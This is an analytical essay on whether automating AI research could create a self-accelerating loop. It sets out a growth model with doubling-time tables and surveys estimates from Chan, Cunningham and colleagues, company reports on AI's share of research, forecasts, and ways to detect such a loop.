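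The closest precedent for AI research that produces more AI researchers is human population growth. More people had more ideas, and better tools and farming fed more people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that over the last million years population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. This suggests that such a loop can speed up for a very long time without a jump. But children take many years to grow up, while a company can copy a finished model at once.

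### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard model for this kind of feedback. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, or how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let $E$ be the research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,\frac{E^{a}}{A^{b}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $b$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. $E$ is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to

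$$A^{\,a-b}$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate, so the next doubling takes less time. If $a-b$ is 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last ($2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$). If $a-b$ is −0.2, each takes 115% as long, and progress gradually slows.

In the next table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the estimate that Chan and colleagues use for recent gains from software alone. The last row uses their central value for $a-b$.

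| $a-b$ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 15.7 months | 91 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.2 | 4.5 months | 2.6 months | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months | 18 months |

None of these rows contains a jump, because the software still passes through every intermediate level. But the tenth doubling in the last row takes only about twelve days. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that AI may have to take on more of the safety work when progress is that fast, because people would have little time to notice and react to problems.

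People outside the company would see only the models it releases. If research ran at ten times today's pace and a new model came out every three months, each model would contain 30 months of progress at today's pace, a jump of 27 months by AI Impacts' formula. For every release to be a ten-year jump, research would have to run at 41 times today's pace. With $a-b$ at 0.39, this would require software about 14,000 times as efficient as today's, not far short of the 22,000-fold gain researchers have estimated for 2012 to 2023. A smooth loop inside a company could therefore produce large jumps for everyone else, but only if much improvement is still possible.

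Taken literally, the formula makes $A$ infinite at a definite date whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. In the last row, this happens after about 19 months. Ord doubts anyone in the field believes this will happen. He shows that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for one round of the loop shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least three months, progress can still be faster than exponential, but the almost vertical part of the curve disappears.

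He also notes that the model describes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. Since AI could improve in both ways, he thinks the model may work as a lower bound, though a model of rising intelligence is still missing.

### What could slow the loop down

AIs that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Epoch AI has estimated that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training. Millions of AI researchers would have to share the chips available for this work. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some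 large-scale results from very small experiments, though such experiments would have understated the transformer's advantage.

Tasks that AI cannot do are another limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes whose computing costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose that two processes cost the same, and that AI makes the second one 100 times more efficient. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and improving the second process further would barely help. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. AI will probably help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in finding new designs. Some of the easy gains are also limited. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice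 as fast.

An AI could also become much better at AI research without improving much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might extend to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but progress could lag in fields such as biology, where AI may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory results. AI that does AI research could then cause a jump in some skills long before it caused one in general ability.

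Training also takes time. Eth and Davidson (2025) examined both this and the cost of experiments in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and concluded that AI developers might find ways around them. For example, developers can keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far this can go.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

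Eth and Davidson argued that feedback from AI research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even without more chips. They based this on evidence about how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 for three areas of AI research. The central values of $a/b$ lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so the loop would speed up in all three. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values below one, at which progress would fade.

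On average, $a$ is 1.40 and $b$ is 1.01. With these values, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation.

The value of 1.40 for $a$ is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. In the growth theory Ord describes, $a$ cannot be above one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If we set $a$ to one and keep its ratio to $b$ the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

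The value may be high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the ratio upwards. They also mention errors in the opposite direction, since most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it is today, with people still doing much of the work. They express capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that the return to research ($a/b$) is about one, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. Under that assumption, the loop sustains itself if the extra 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires each point to make research about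 15% more productive.

Their estimate of the actual effect is 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive in early 2026. In February 2025, by contrast, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. The best model that Cunningham and colleagues compare is 16 points above the one Anthropic released that month, and

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

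Researchers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the effect to between 2% and 4% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but this depends on uncertain inputs. One estimate they list is that software becomes ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. If so, the threshold falls to about 7%, which an effect of 9% would exceed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research effort may therefore be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In their note for METR, two of them call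 the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The two papers are compatible. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation, and they agree that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close to it.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots. From 2025, AI agents edited whole files on their own. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Although code is easy to count, it is a poor measure of research. The number of lines each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, twice the productivity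 gain that staff reported.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes it with only high-level supervision from people. The estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. When Anthropic published the figure in September, it noted that it had chosen the definition and that its own models had rated the work.

AI progress did not clearly speed up as a result. The November record on Epoch's index is consistent with the pace having doubled since the summer, but one model is not enough to show that it did. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam objected that, on his reading, models' results on real research tasks at OpenAI have been flat.

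A simple calculation shows why the effect might still be small. If AI did a share $s$ of the work instantly, and people spent all their time on the rest, research would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

With $s$ at 26%, this is only 1.35. It rises to 5 at 80%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Naam's objection is therefore good evidence against a strong loop in 2026, but weak evidence about what will happen when AI does nearly everything. On this calculation, the last few tasks matter far more than the first ones, so the pace of research could jump if AI suddenly became able to do them. Shortages of computing power would reduce the effect, and the last tasks may be the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

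Deciding what to try next is one of the difficult tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. If this trend continues, the need for human judgement may not delay automation for long.

OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart on which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much research they produce.

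Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He co-founded Anthropic, so he has unusual access to the evidence but also a stake in the outcome. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both views could be right, because AI might be able to do the research without making progress three times as fast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

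### Signs of a loop taking hold

Evidence that AI research had become self-reinforcing would have to be software that improves faster and faster while staff and chips grow no faster than before. Faster progress alone would not prove it, because that could also come from growth in chips and staff. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff.

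This would be hard to see at first. With $a-b$ at 0.39, the first three doublings would take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, or 10.5 months together, compared with 13.5 months at a steady pace. Estimates of how much software improves in a year range from threefold to tenfold, so nobody outside the companies could reliably detect a three-month difference. After five doublings the gap would be more than eight months, but by then progress would be almost four times as fast as at the start.

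A company could get an earlier answer by randomly assigning an older or a newer model to its research teams and comparing their results. If each additional point on Epoch's index made the teams more than about 15% more productive, the loop would have crossed the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. They also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If extra researchers would hardly help without more computing power, automating the researchers would not help much either.

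The companies hold most of this information. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software improves, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that a company uses for its own research or do not specify what the company must report. Without these figures, outsiders would have to judge progress from finished products, as users of Google Translate did in 2016.
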